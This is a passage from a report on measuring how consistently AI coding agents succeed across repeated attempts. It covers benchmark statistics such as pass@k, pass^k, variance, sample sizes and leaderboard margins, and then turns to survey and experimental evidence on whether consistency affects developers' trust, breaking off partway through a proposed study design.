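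In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that models trained this way beat the originals at pass@1 but fell behind them at large k. The finding started a dispute about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Milletarì and Kundu lean towards the second view for their model, but allow that some previously unsolved tasks may have benefited.

A new calculation from their counts supports that reservation. The original model failed all 20 attempts at about 54 tasks, and 35 of these remained unsolved after training. The trained model must therefore have solved about 19 tasks that the original never did, and because pass@20 barely moved, it must have failed about as many that the original had solved. These data can't settle the dispute, because some of these changes are chance (a task with p = 0.05 stays unsolved through 20 attempts 36% of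 the time) and because the original solved 89% of the tasks at least once, which left little room for pass@20 to rise.

A developer could instead reward pass@k or pass^k directly, though this would somewhat reduce performance on the other score. Pass@5 gains most when low success probabilities rise, so training for it would concentrate on tasks the model seldom solves and do almost nothing to raise a 90% success rate to 100%. Training for pass^5 would mostly improve performance on tasks the model already solves fairly reliably. It would rarely start improving performance on hard tasks, because at p = 0.1 all five runs succeed only once in 100,000 sets of five.

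For code, Bjarnason and colleagues' data include both Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, a version of it with further training on coding tasks. By the rough method used above, pass^2 in R2E-Gym was about 14% for the original and 23% for DeepSWE-preview. DeepSWE-preview was more reliable even though its results changed from run to run about as often as the original's. At temperature 0, however, it did worse than the original (19.2% against 22.3%), so the gain depended on the sampling setting.

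### Clearer instructions and reused plans

An agent may also fail because the request has several reasonable readings and the grading program accepts only one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this on OSWorld by rewriting the instructions to state what the program checks. In other tests, they kept the original instructions and allowed up to five retries, either telling the agent only that it had failed or having a simulated user explain what was wrong. The table gives pass^3.

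| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries, told only of failure | Retries, told what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, clearer instructions helped as much as several retries. Kimi gained much more from retries, which suggests that ambiguity caused a smaller share of its failures. These gains are probably larger than a developer would see, because the rewritten instructions and the simulated user's advice both drew on the grading program. A developer knows what the result should be but may not know in advance which detail the agent will get wrong.

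The researchers also turned earlier runs into a written plan and gave it to the agent before it tried the same task again. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round, then rose to 66.2% after the second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that the program reviewing the runs missed changes Claude had made by writing code. The method requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded, and it helps only when the same task comes up again.

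OSWorld tests the use of desktop software, so there is no evidence of this kind that either remedy works for programming. Clearer instructions seem more likely than reused plans to help there, because bug reports often leave out details that hidden tests check. Reused plans would suit a weekly task, such as updating a project's dependencies, better than a bug that a developer fixes once.

### Changing the harness

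Changing the harness has had mixed results on coding tasks. On Hamdi and colleagues' engineering tasks, for example, using OpenHands raised Claude Opus 5's pass^3 but lowered Kimi K3's.

In the history of Qwen Code, versions with a larger share of new features tended to solve more tasks but used more tokens. Drops in quality most often followed changes to the parts of the harness that communicate with the model or decide which earlier text it receives. Every harmful update that Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced in detail had passed the project's automated checks, because those checks test whether the harness runs correctly, not how often the agent succeeds. A project could run a fixed set of tasks before each release, but with 50 tasks and two runs of each, it would catch only large drops in quality.

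## How many tasks and attempts does a sound comparison need?

The smallest difference a test can detect depends on the number of tasks, the number of attempts per task, and whether the result must hold for tasks outside the test.

A benchmark score is an average over N tasks. If those tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, luck enters twice, in which tasks the sample contains and in how the attempts at them turn out. With R attempts at each task,

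variance of the score = (between-task variance + within-task variance / R) / N.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. Adding tasks shrinks both terms of the variance, but adding attempts per task shrinks only the second.

### Two questions, two margins of error

When estimating how well an agent does on these exact tasks, the between-task term drops out because the choice of tasks adds no error. That leaves within-task variance / (N × R), which more attempts can make as small as needed. Estimating how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind requires the whole formula, and the variance cannot fall below between-task variance / N, however many attempts the agent makes.

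For DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, for example, the within-task and between-task variances on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified are both roughly 0.11. Running each task nine times instead of once cuts the standard error for those 500 tasks from 1.5 points to 0.5. For new tasks, it falls only from 2.1 points to 1.6.

A common mistake is to treat all N × R attempts as independent, as if each were at a different task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 0.48. Pooling the 400 attempts gave a standard error of 0.025, while the correct calculation for generalizing to new tasks gave 0.073. With a standard error of 0.073, the 400 attempts are about as precise as single attempts at 46 different tasks. Adding attempts kept reducing the pooled standard error, although the test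 still contained only 20 tasks.

Pooling understates the variance for new tasks by a factor of 1 + (R − 1) × ICC, where R is the number of attempts per task. With five attempts and an ICC of 0.74, the factor is about 4, so the interval is about half as wide as it should be. For the fixed set of tasks, pooling overstates the variance because it counts the differences between tasks as noise.

Zhou and colleagues found both errors in their LeetCode data. For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the 99 problems in the test. GPT-4.1's pooled interval, for example, is 8.6 points wide, but it should be about 18 points wide for new problems and about 4 for these 99.

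They then ranked their 16 models and tested whether each was better than the next one down, resampling the problems to represent new ones. The test could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs at the 95% level, including all the pairs among the top three. The other three pairs were 6.9 to 8.3 points apart.

The verdict on a pair of models can depend on whether the comparison is limited to the tested problems or extends to others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed 69.1% of attempts and Qwen-Plus 63.6%, and this was one of the twelve unresolved pairs. For the 99 tested problems alone, a new calculation from the published within-task variances puts the margin on the 5.5-point gap at ±3.1 points. Flash-Lite is therefore very probably better at these problems, but the evidence that it would be better at other LeetCode problems is weaker.

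The formula for new tasks also assumes that the benchmark is a random sample of such tasks, but it rarely is. Zhou and colleagues took the newest public problems, and other benchmark makers pick tasks by hand. Milletarì and Kundu point out that running more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### How much repetition can buy

Dividing the variance for one attempt per task by the variance for infinitely many gives the most that repetition can achieve:

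(between + within) / between = 1 + within / between.

This limit equals 1 divided by the ICC, and its median in Zhou and colleagues' data is 1.34. Interval width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited attempts would narrow the median model's interval by about 14%. The reduction ranges from 2% for Qwen-Turbo, which almost always repeats its result, to 23% for Gemini 3 Flash.

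Repetition helps more on tests with many borderline tasks than on these LeetCode problems, few of which gave mixed results. It could narrow the interval by up to 29% with an ICC of about 0.5, as for DeepSWE-preview, and by up to 39% with AgentLens's ICC of 0.37. Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example where success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two attempts per question remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds.

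Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get a more precise score. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so chances above one half become 1 and those below become 0. This eliminates the within-task variance but triples the between-task variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one attempt stays the same, but repetition can no longer reduce it.

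### Dividing a budget between tasks and attempts

If adding tasks took no extra work, the best way to predict performance on new tasks would be to attempt as many tasks as the budget allows, once each. With DeepSWE-preview's variances, one attempt at each of 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.1 points, while the same number of attempts split across 100 tasks, five per task, gives 3.7 points.

Good tasks do cost money, though, because someone has to write them and check their tests. Suppose each new task costs T and each attempt costs A. A budget B then pays for N = B / (T + R × A) tasks. Putting this into the variance formula gives

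(between + within / R) × (T + R × A) / B.

Multiplied out, the parts that depend on R are between × A × R, which grows with R, and within × T / R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of attempts is

R = √(within × T / (between × A)).

Take variances close to GPT-4.1's, 0.055 within tasks and 0.19 between them. If a task costs $50 and an attempt $1, the best R is √(0.055 × 50 / 0.19), or 3.8. A budget of $5,400 allows these choices:

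| Attempts per task | Tasks | Standard error for new tasks | Standard error for these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 4.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 4 | 100 | 4.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 77 | 5.0 points | 0.6 points |

The number of attempts per task hardly affects the precision of estimates for new tasks. Even twenty attempts per task, five times the best number, increase the standard error by only half a point. Zhou and colleagues found a similarly small effect in their own data and concluded that precision is not the main reason to repeat attempts. Repeated attempts are necessary to calculate the ICC, the repetition limit and the interval for the fixed set. They recommend running a pilot with two or three runs and spending the rest of the budget on more problems.

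The cost of a task per agent also depends on how many agents will attempt it. If 20 agents share the benchmark, each agent's share of a $50 task is $2.50, and the best R in this example drops below 1, which in practice means a single attempt. Zhou and colleagues present the formula as an illustration, since real costs vary from task to task.

### When many attempts are necessary

Some aims, such as estimating pass^k, need far more than two or three attempts per task. The unbiased estimator of pass^k needs at least k attempts and is very noisy with only k. For a task with a success probability of 0.9, the true pass^5 is 0.59, but five attempts can only produce an estimate of 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.49. With 20 attempts, the standard deviation falls to 0.23, according to the exact variance formula that Milletarì and Kundu derive. Averaged over 100 such tasks, the standard error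 would be about 5 percentage points with five attempts per task and 2 points with 20.

Detecting a small gain on a fixed benchmark is another. For a difference Δ between two agents whose total scores each have a run-to-run standard deviation σ, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs per agent as

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in their experiments, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent, a 1-point gain takes 36, and a 10-point gain takes only one. The number of runs depends heavily on σ. Over the range they observed, from 0.7 to 1.8 points, the number needed to detect a 1-point gain rises from 8 to 51.

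With only one task, luck can't average out across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use nearly the same formula, 16σ²/Δ², but σ is now the standard deviation between attempts at their flight-delay task. Separating the best and worst of three harnesses would take about 39 runs of each with GLM-5.3 and 113 with GLM-5.3 Flash. Separating the two models, which differed more, would take 21 runs of each. The 39 and 113 are probably too low, because they picked out the harness gaps after seeing the results, whereas they had planned the model comparison in advance.

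A pass/fail score can need even more attempts. By the same rule, distinguishing a success probability of 0.6 from 0.7 on a single task takes about 360 attempts by each agent, though distinguishing 0.5 from 0.9 takes 17.

Finding one good program takes fewer runs than ranking the agents that write them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated the effect of running an agent three times, rejecting programs that broke the data rules and keeping the one with the best score on the development data. This improved the median program's score on the hidden flights by 0.0081, which is more than the gap between any two harnesses using the same model. Three runs were still too few to show which harness was better.

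The recommendations of two, nine and a hundred runs do not conflict, because they answer different questions:

| Question | Source of luck | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| How would the agent do on new tasks? | choice of tasks and outcomes of attempts | mainly more tasks |
| Which agent is better on this benchmark? | outcomes of attempts | more tasks or more attempts |
| Which agent is better at this one task? | outcomes of attempts at that task | only more attempts |

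A comparison on a fixed benchmark needs about 16 × within-task variance / Δ² total attempts per agent, regardless of how many tasks the benchmark has. Nine runs of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, give 4,500 attempts. A benchmark with 50 tasks and the same within-task variance would need 90 runs to reach the same precision.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Two agents usually find many of the same tasks hard. If both attempt the same tasks, an analyst can subtract one agent's share of passes from the other's on each task, and much of the difficulty cancels out. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever possible. The variance of the average difference is

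(variance across tasks of p_A − p_B + (within_A + within_B) / R) / N,

where p_A and p_B are the two agents' success probabilities on a task. The more closely these rise and fall together, the smaller the first term.

Pairing does not reduce the within-task terms, so repeated attempts help more in a comparison than the 14% figure suggests. If the success probabilities of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the LeetCode problems had a correlation of 0.8 (an assumption, since the actual correlation isn't published), unlimited attempts could narrow the interval for the difference by about a third. When two versions of one agent differ only by a small change, the first term may be close to zero, and the number of attempts then matters nearly as much as the number of tasks.

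Miller rearranges the formula to find how many questions a test needs. In one example, two models' scores have no within-question noise, are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time then takes about 730 questions. Miller gives 969 because the paper uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, which should be 1/12. With one pass/fail attempt per question, the number rises to about 3,600. Coding benchmarks with 80 to 500 tasks are therefore too small to show that a 3-point lead would carry over to new tasks, unless the two agents are very similar.

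Reports of paired results should also specify whether the margin of error covers only the tasks tested or new tasks as well. Milletarì and Kundu report that Qwen3.8-27B gained 14.5 points in banking support after further training, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Recalculating from the other published figures gives 1.2 points from run-to-run noise alone, so the reported error appears to apply only to the 104 banking tasks in the test. For new banking tasks, the error could be 1.2 to 4.5 points, depending on how evenly the training helped across tasks. The banking gain is clear even at 4.5 points, but the retail gain was 3.9 points and its error for new tasks could be as high as 5.9, so that improvement may not carry over to new tasks.

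### Small benchmarks and related tasks

The usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions to see how often such intervals contain the true value. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

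The failure is most obvious when an agent passes every task. Ten passes on ten tasks give an estimated variance of zero, so the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a formula for proportions, gives roughly 72% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval when the agent attempts each question only once.

The Wilson formula assumes that every result is independent, so it does not suit repeated attempts at the same task. In tests on grouped questions, only a Bayesian beta-binomial model that accounted for the groups gave correct intervals at every size tested. This model can also handle repeated attempts if each task is treated as a group. The choice of method matters less at around 100 tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with 99 problems and five runs, intervals from a bootstrap that resampled both problems and runs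 contained the true value about 95% of the time.

Tasks can also resemble one another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used public results from 129 agents on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 repositories. For a typical agent, differences between repositories accounted for only 3.4% of the variance in outcomes, but even this reduces precision when many tasks share a repository. Forty tasks from two repositories measured an agent about as precisely as 26 tasks chosen at random, while 40 tasks from eight repositories were slightly more precise than 40 chosen at random.

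The factor for pooled attempts also applies here, with repositories in place of tasks and tasks in place of attempts. If the ten tasks from each IDE-Bench repository are as alike as tasks that share a SWE-bench repository, the variance for tasks from new repositories is 1 + 9 × 0.034, or 1.3, times the variance calculated for 80 independent tasks, and the interval should be 14% wider. Near-copies of the same task increase the variance much more. On a set of school mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates and 2.7 points with 100 different templates.

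A team can estimate such effects before spending anything. Qiu found that results from ten earlier agents predicted how much precision a typical new agent would lose, usually to within a few percent for tasks from two or more repositories. Results from only three agents predicted the loss nearly as well.

### Cheaper tests during development

Few developers can run thousands of attempts each time they change an instruction. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) describes a way to pick a small, fixed set of tasks for such comparisons. It uses published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks (unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview). In those results, each combination of model and reasoning setting attempted every task four times.

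The method ranks tasks by how well a single attempt tracks the score on the full benchmark. It records the share of newly required tests passed, rather than a pass or fail, and converts each task's share to the scale of the full score. Then it works down the ranking and takes the tasks that fit the budget. Most tasks predicted the full score poorly when run once. Only 22 of the 113 had a correlation with it of at least 0.5 in 95% of simulated draws.

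Conn tried the method on Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which are 20.3 points apart on the full benchmark. Running each model once on nine tasks should be enough to show the difference, at a total cost of $113 compared with $3,064 for the full set of attempts. This is a projection from published data, and a gap this large can be found without a sensitive test.

In Conn's own development work, an agent's score rose from 36.5% to 42.4% over 13 evaluations on eight fixed tasks as its instructions were revised. Chance could easily produce a gain of that size (p = 0.33), and repeats of unchanged versions differed by up to 4.3 points. The cost of a run fell from $4.18 to $1.75, and it fell on all eight tasks, which is much stronger evidence of a real change (p = 0.008). A small task set can therefore be enough to detect large changes in score or consistent changes in cost. But its results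 are weak evidence about other tasks, and a developer who keeps revising instructions against the same eight tasks may fit the instructions to them.

Published results may not transfer to another harness either. They predicted a score near zero on the eight tasks for GPT-5.6 Luna at its low reasoning setting, but the model scored 20% in OpenAI's Codex harness. Conn therefore advises running the starting version in the intended harness first.

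### What leaderboards show

Leaderboards have begun to include repeated attempts. Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires five attempts at every task and reports a margin beside each score. In mid-2026, Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 led with 83.4% ± 2.2, ahead of Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% ± 2.0. The 0.3-point gap is smaller than either margin, so the order is not good evidence that one is better than the other.

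The leaderboard doesn't define its margins, and for larger gaps the definition matters. GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% ± 2.4 in another harness, Terminus 2, which is 5.2 points lower than in Codex CLI. If the margins are 95% intervals, the difference has a margin of about 3.3 points and is probably real. If they are standard errors, the margin is about 6.4 points, and chance could explain the gap. (A paired comparison of the two harnesses would be more precise in both cases.)

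The announcement of Terminal-Bench 3.0 gave no margins of error for its two best results, 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.8% for Claude Fable 5. The benchmark had 74 tasks, and the two models made 272 and 265 attempts, respectively. Even the pooled formula, which produces margins that are too narrow for new tasks, gives each score a margin of more than 5 points.

### What an evaluation should report

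Miller, Zhou and colleagues and Bjarnason and colleagues each recommend part of what readers need to judge a result. Together with the problems described above, their advice suggests this list:

- the number of tasks, the repositories they come from and the number of attempts at each
- pass@1 with a 95% interval, and whether the interval applies to these tasks or to new ones
- the within-task and between-task variances, from which readers can calculate the ICC and the other interval
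- for a comparison, the average difference on the same tasks, with its own interval
- pass@k and pass^k, with the value of k and the estimator
- the number of successes on every task
- the model, harness version, sampling settings and resource limits, and how the evaluation scored timeouts and system faults

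## Does consistency make developers trust and use a coding assistant more?

The coding tests described so far ran without developers taking part. Researchers who publish such tests often assume that an inconsistent assistant loses its users' trust. Mateega and colleagues make that claim in the IDE-Bench paper, and Rabanser and colleagues write that inconsistent approvals or denials "erode user trust". Both groups measured models but did not measure how people reacted to them.

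Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people worldwide, who named unreliability more often than any other concern about AI. But that category combined hallucinations, inaccuracies and the work of checking for them. People who complain about wrong answers may not care whether a second try would have given a different result.

There is little direct evidence about developers. The most relevant experiment used online workers and an invented task, and it supports only the narrower claim that people use a tool better when they can predict its failures.

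### Why predictable failures should help

Suppose an assistant always fixes a project's Python code and always fails on its Rust code. A developer who knows this can hand over the Python work and write the Rust code themselves. If the assistant fails just as often but at random, the developer has to check every result or let some bugs through.

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system behaves. An accurate one leads to appropriate reliance, which means trusting a tool as much as its abilities justify, a term associated with Lee and See's 2004 work on trust in automation. People who trust a tool too little do work it could have done, and people who trust it too much miss its errors. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) mentions clinicians who made more errors than average when they saw incorrect AI predictions. More trust is therefore not an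 improvement in itself, and a developer who distrusts an assistant that fails half the time is relying on it appropriately.

Rabanser and colleagues take a stronger position, drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering. They prefer a system that fails predictably to one that fails less often but without warning. For coding, that surely depends on how rare the failures are. Few developers would swap an assistant that succeeds 98% of the time on every task for one that solves the same half of its tasks every time and fails the rest.

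A high ICC doesn't guarantee that a developer can predict failures either. The forecaster in the earlier explanation of the ICC knew each task's success probability, but a developer has to guess it from how the task looks. An agent whose attempts at any given task either all succeed or all fail has an ICC of 1, but it could still seem random to a developer if the bugs it can't fix look just like the ones it can.

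### An experiment on predictable errors

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn when to trust an AI system. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to play a game set on an assembly line. For each object, an AI recommended whether to label it defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer.

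Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers generated the right answers at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting its recommendation earns an average of 4p − 16(1 − p) cents, which is above zero only when p is more than 0.8. Suppose Marvin is right about 80% of objects. If all its errors are on small circles, a worker who knows this can accept all its other recommendations and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. If the errors fall at random, the average gains and losses from accepting everything are both 3.2 cents, so Marvin is worth nothing. With a penalty of 4 cents instead of 16, Marvin would still be worth 2.4 cents per object even if its errors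 were random. Predictability therefore matters more when the penalty for an uncaught error is larger.

In the experiment, Marvin's errors followed a rule based on visible features, such as "wrong on small circles". Bansal and colleagues varied how strictly the errors followed it:

| Chance of an error where the rule applies | Chance of an error elsewhere | Share of workers choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|
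| 100% | 0% | rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | rose towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | stayed near 50% |

Workers could cope with a rule that had exceptions as long as Marvin was always right elsewhere, but they barely improved when errors could occur anywhere. They also scored lower when the rule had two parts (such as "red squares or small circles") and when the objects had more visible features.

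Even a strict rule took time to learn. One worker, whose Marvin was wrong on small circles, first learned to override it on small red circles but then made mistakes on small blue ones. Most of the worker's mistakes came in about the first 45 rounds.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate systems can lead to different team performance. They recommend choosing the system whose errors are less random when accuracy is similar, and sometimes even when that system is slightly less accurate.

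The result on randomness is less clear-cut because the rule was both harder to learn and less worth learning, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. In the last condition, Marvin was right only 85% of the time where the rule did not apply, so accepting its advice there earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the first condition. A worker who gave up and always pressed the button would have lost little.

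Bansal and colleagues also report that in the 70% condition there were more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the workers trusted it. Some of that distrust was probably justified, because where the rule applied, Marvin was right only 30% of the time, far below the 80% that made accepting worthwhile.

Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't really trying. That may also have removed workers who tried but never found the rule, so the results probably describe the better learners.

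### How far this carries over to programming

Marvin's errors varied from object to object, not from run to run, and no worker could ask for a second recommendation on the same object. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a system's errors can look random: the system simplifies difficult cases, it uses information the person can't see, or the outcome is inherently hard to predict. None of these requires the system to give different answers when it repeats a task.

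Someone who tries each task only once, however, can't distinguish the two kinds of randomness. If a developer asks an assistant to fix 20 similar bugs and gets 15 working repairs, they can't tell without repeating the attempts whether it had a 75% chance on each bug or was certain to fix those 15 and fail on the other five. The experiment therefore supports making failures easy to recognise in advance, but only indirectly supports reducing within-task variance.

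The size of the effect could also be different in programming than in the game. Marvin's users found out immediately whether a recommendation was wrong, while a developer may not discover a bug until weeks later, which makes the pattern of errors harder to learn. But predicting failures matters less in programming because developers can read the code and run tests before accepting it, while Marvin's users couldn't inspect a recommendation first.

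Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which updating an AI to a more accurate version could make the team perform worse, because the update introduced errors on cases where people had learned to trust the AI. Some coding harnesses have several releases a week, so what a developer has learned about an assistant may soon be out of date. The Stack Overflow opinion piece *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares AI tools to a kitchen knife that keeps changing its shape, weight and edge. That comparison is about change over time, but an assistant could give different results on identical runs even without an update.

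Experiments since the Marvin experiment have not filled the gap. Narayanan and Feigh (2025) studied a person working with two AI agents in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*. The whole team did worse when the two agents had incompatible models of each other, but the experiment did not involve programmers or vary how random the errors were. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes research comparing different patterns of AI errors as scarce.

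### What developers report

Surveys reach many more people than experiments, but they usually measure trust in AI output in general. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents at work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
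| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four kinds of trust and reports that 87% of developers have some trust in AI output, compared with 31% in 2025. Much of the increase probably comes from the new answer options, because a developer who trusts a result only after checking it counts as trusting in 2026 but might well have chosen "distrust" a year earlier.

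The most popular answer suggests that developers don't need to know in advance whether a result will be right if they can easily check it. If so, a more consistent assistant would save them some retries and repairs but might not change which tasks they delegate.

Their choice of tasks fits this explanation. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), the most common uses of AI in development are writing code in familiar areas (67%) and debugging (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live software. Developers can judge familiar code quickly, and a failure in a live system does more harm. But company rules could produce the same pattern, so the figures don't show that developers chose tasks by predicting where AI would fail.

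Google's *How are developers using AI?* reports that 65% of respondents to the company's 2025 DORA survey relied heavily on AI for software development, and over 80% thought it had made them more productive. Global Finance's *Developers On AI* reports from the same research that only 24% trusted AI "a lot" or "a great deal", while 30% trusted it "a little" or "not at all".

Part of the gap between the 65% who relied on AI and the 24% who trusted it, which Google calls a "trust and productivity paradox", comes from using different cutoffs. The 65% includes 37% who relied on AI "a moderate amount", while the 24% includes only people who trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal". Only 28% relied on it that much, which is close to the 24%, though these totals don't show whether the two groups were the same people.

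A 2026 survey by Sonar found a different mismatch. Although 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% always check it before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded history). Sonar sells tools that check code, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the risk. Developers who skip some checks could be careless, or they could be relying on their assistant appropriately because they know which kinds of code it nearly always gets right. To find out, researchers would need to know how often the unchecked code was wrong.

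Other industry surveys suggest that checking AI's work has become a burden. *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (InfoQ, 2026) covers research by the software company Atlassian. The share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week with AI dropped from 68% to 26% in a year, and engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report by the programming-tool company JetBrains in which teams mention pressure on code reviews and concerns about reliability. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that AI agents are now among developers' top tools for writing and testing code, but that people still manually check what goes into production.

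These figures concern AI output in general, not differences between attempts at the same request. A developer who worries about reliability may be using an assistant that fails at random or one that fails on the same tasks every time. The effort of checking also depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much code it writes, so more checking is not evidence of greater inconsistency.

### Use can rise while trust falls

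Mateega and colleagues' claim would matter commercially if developers stopped using assistants they didn't trust. Stack Overflow's surveys show that use and trust can move in opposite directions, at least for AI tools as a whole. *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the share with a positive view fell from 72.0% to 59.7%, and the share with a negative view rose from 6.4% to 20.4%.

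The share of developers who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code also fell, from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Stack Overflow now gives a slightly lower figure of 31% for 2025. It added a neutral answer that year, which probably accounts for some of the fall.

Several explanations are possible. Later adopters may have been more sceptical than the enthusiasts who came first, or employers may have required the tools. Developers may also have learned from experience where the tools go wrong, in which case falling trust could reflect a move towards appropriate reliance.

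Opinions have since stopped getting worse. In 2026, 62% of respondents had a favourable view of AI tools, slightly more than in 2025, as did 71% of daily users. People who like AI are also more likely to use it every day, so the higher figure for daily users does not show that using AI makes people like it.

The samples and a change in question wording also limit what these trends can show. Our World in Data points out that respondents are not a random sample, since people who often use Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. The survey's question about AI use changed in 2026, from whether people use AI tools in their development process to whether they use AI tools or agents in their role at work.

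The surveys don't compare consistent assistants with inconsistent ones either. Developers might quickly switch from an inconsistent assistant to a more consistent competitor even as their overall use of AI grows.

### Developers rarely repeat the same request exactly

Benchmarks measure consistency by repeating the same request from the same starting state. Developers seldom do this. When an attempt fails, they usually reword the request, add details or point out the mistake, and the files may have changed by then. The within-task variance on a benchmark could therefore be higher or lower than the variation developers experience.

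Repeating a task with a single wording would understate how much results vary between developers if the assistant is sensitive to wording. Suppose an agent always fixes a certain bug when the request names the faulty file and never fixes it otherwise. A benchmark with a single wording would show no variation. But if half of developers name the file, two developers who report the bug in their own words will get different outcomes half the time. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan". They measure robustness to rewording separately, so an agent can score high on outcome consistency and still fail when someone phrases the request differently.

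*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* also gives unpredictable output as a reason people struggle to form accurate mental models of AI. It describes outputs that differ when the inputs differ slightly, which is closer to a developer's experience than a benchmark that repeats exactly the same input.

The benchmark figure would be too high if developers' corrections turned most failures into successes. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' desktop tests, for example, a simulated user's explanations and retries nearly doubled Kimi K2.5's pass^3. A developer who explains and retries in the same way might find an inconsistent assistant fairly dependable, though slower.

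In a conversation, an assistant that fails the same way every time may frustrate developers more than an erratic one, because asking again never helps. An erratic assistant could therefore be more popular than a steady one with the same average success rate.

### When consistency earns too much trust

A wrong answer that appears on every attempt can look more trustworthy than one that changes. On one IDE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 11 of 12 tests on all five attempts and never solved the task. A developer who ran the model five times without the hidden tests might see five programs that behave the same way and take the agreement as evidence that they are correct. Disagreement between the attempts would have given the developer a reason to look more closely.

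Steady success creates a similar risk. A developer who has accepted 30 correct changes in a row may stop reading them carefully and miss an error in the 31st. Consistency is supposed to let developers check less, but checking less is harmless only while new tasks resemble the old ones.

A study that measured only how much developers say they trust an assistant could therefore find higher trust even as developers let more bugs through. It would also need to count how often developers accept wrong code and reject correct code.

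### A study that would test the link

The direct test would give developers assistants with the same pass@1 but different within-task variance, and assign the assistants at random. An experiment with two groups would leave open whether developers respond to the variation itself or to how easily they can see a pattern in the failures. Three groups could separate these. With 40 programming tasks and a pass@1 of 75%, the assistants might look like this:

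| Assistant | Which attempts fail | Within-task variance | Tasks solved within two identical attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, visible pattern | every attempt at 10 tasks in one part of the project | 0 | 75% |
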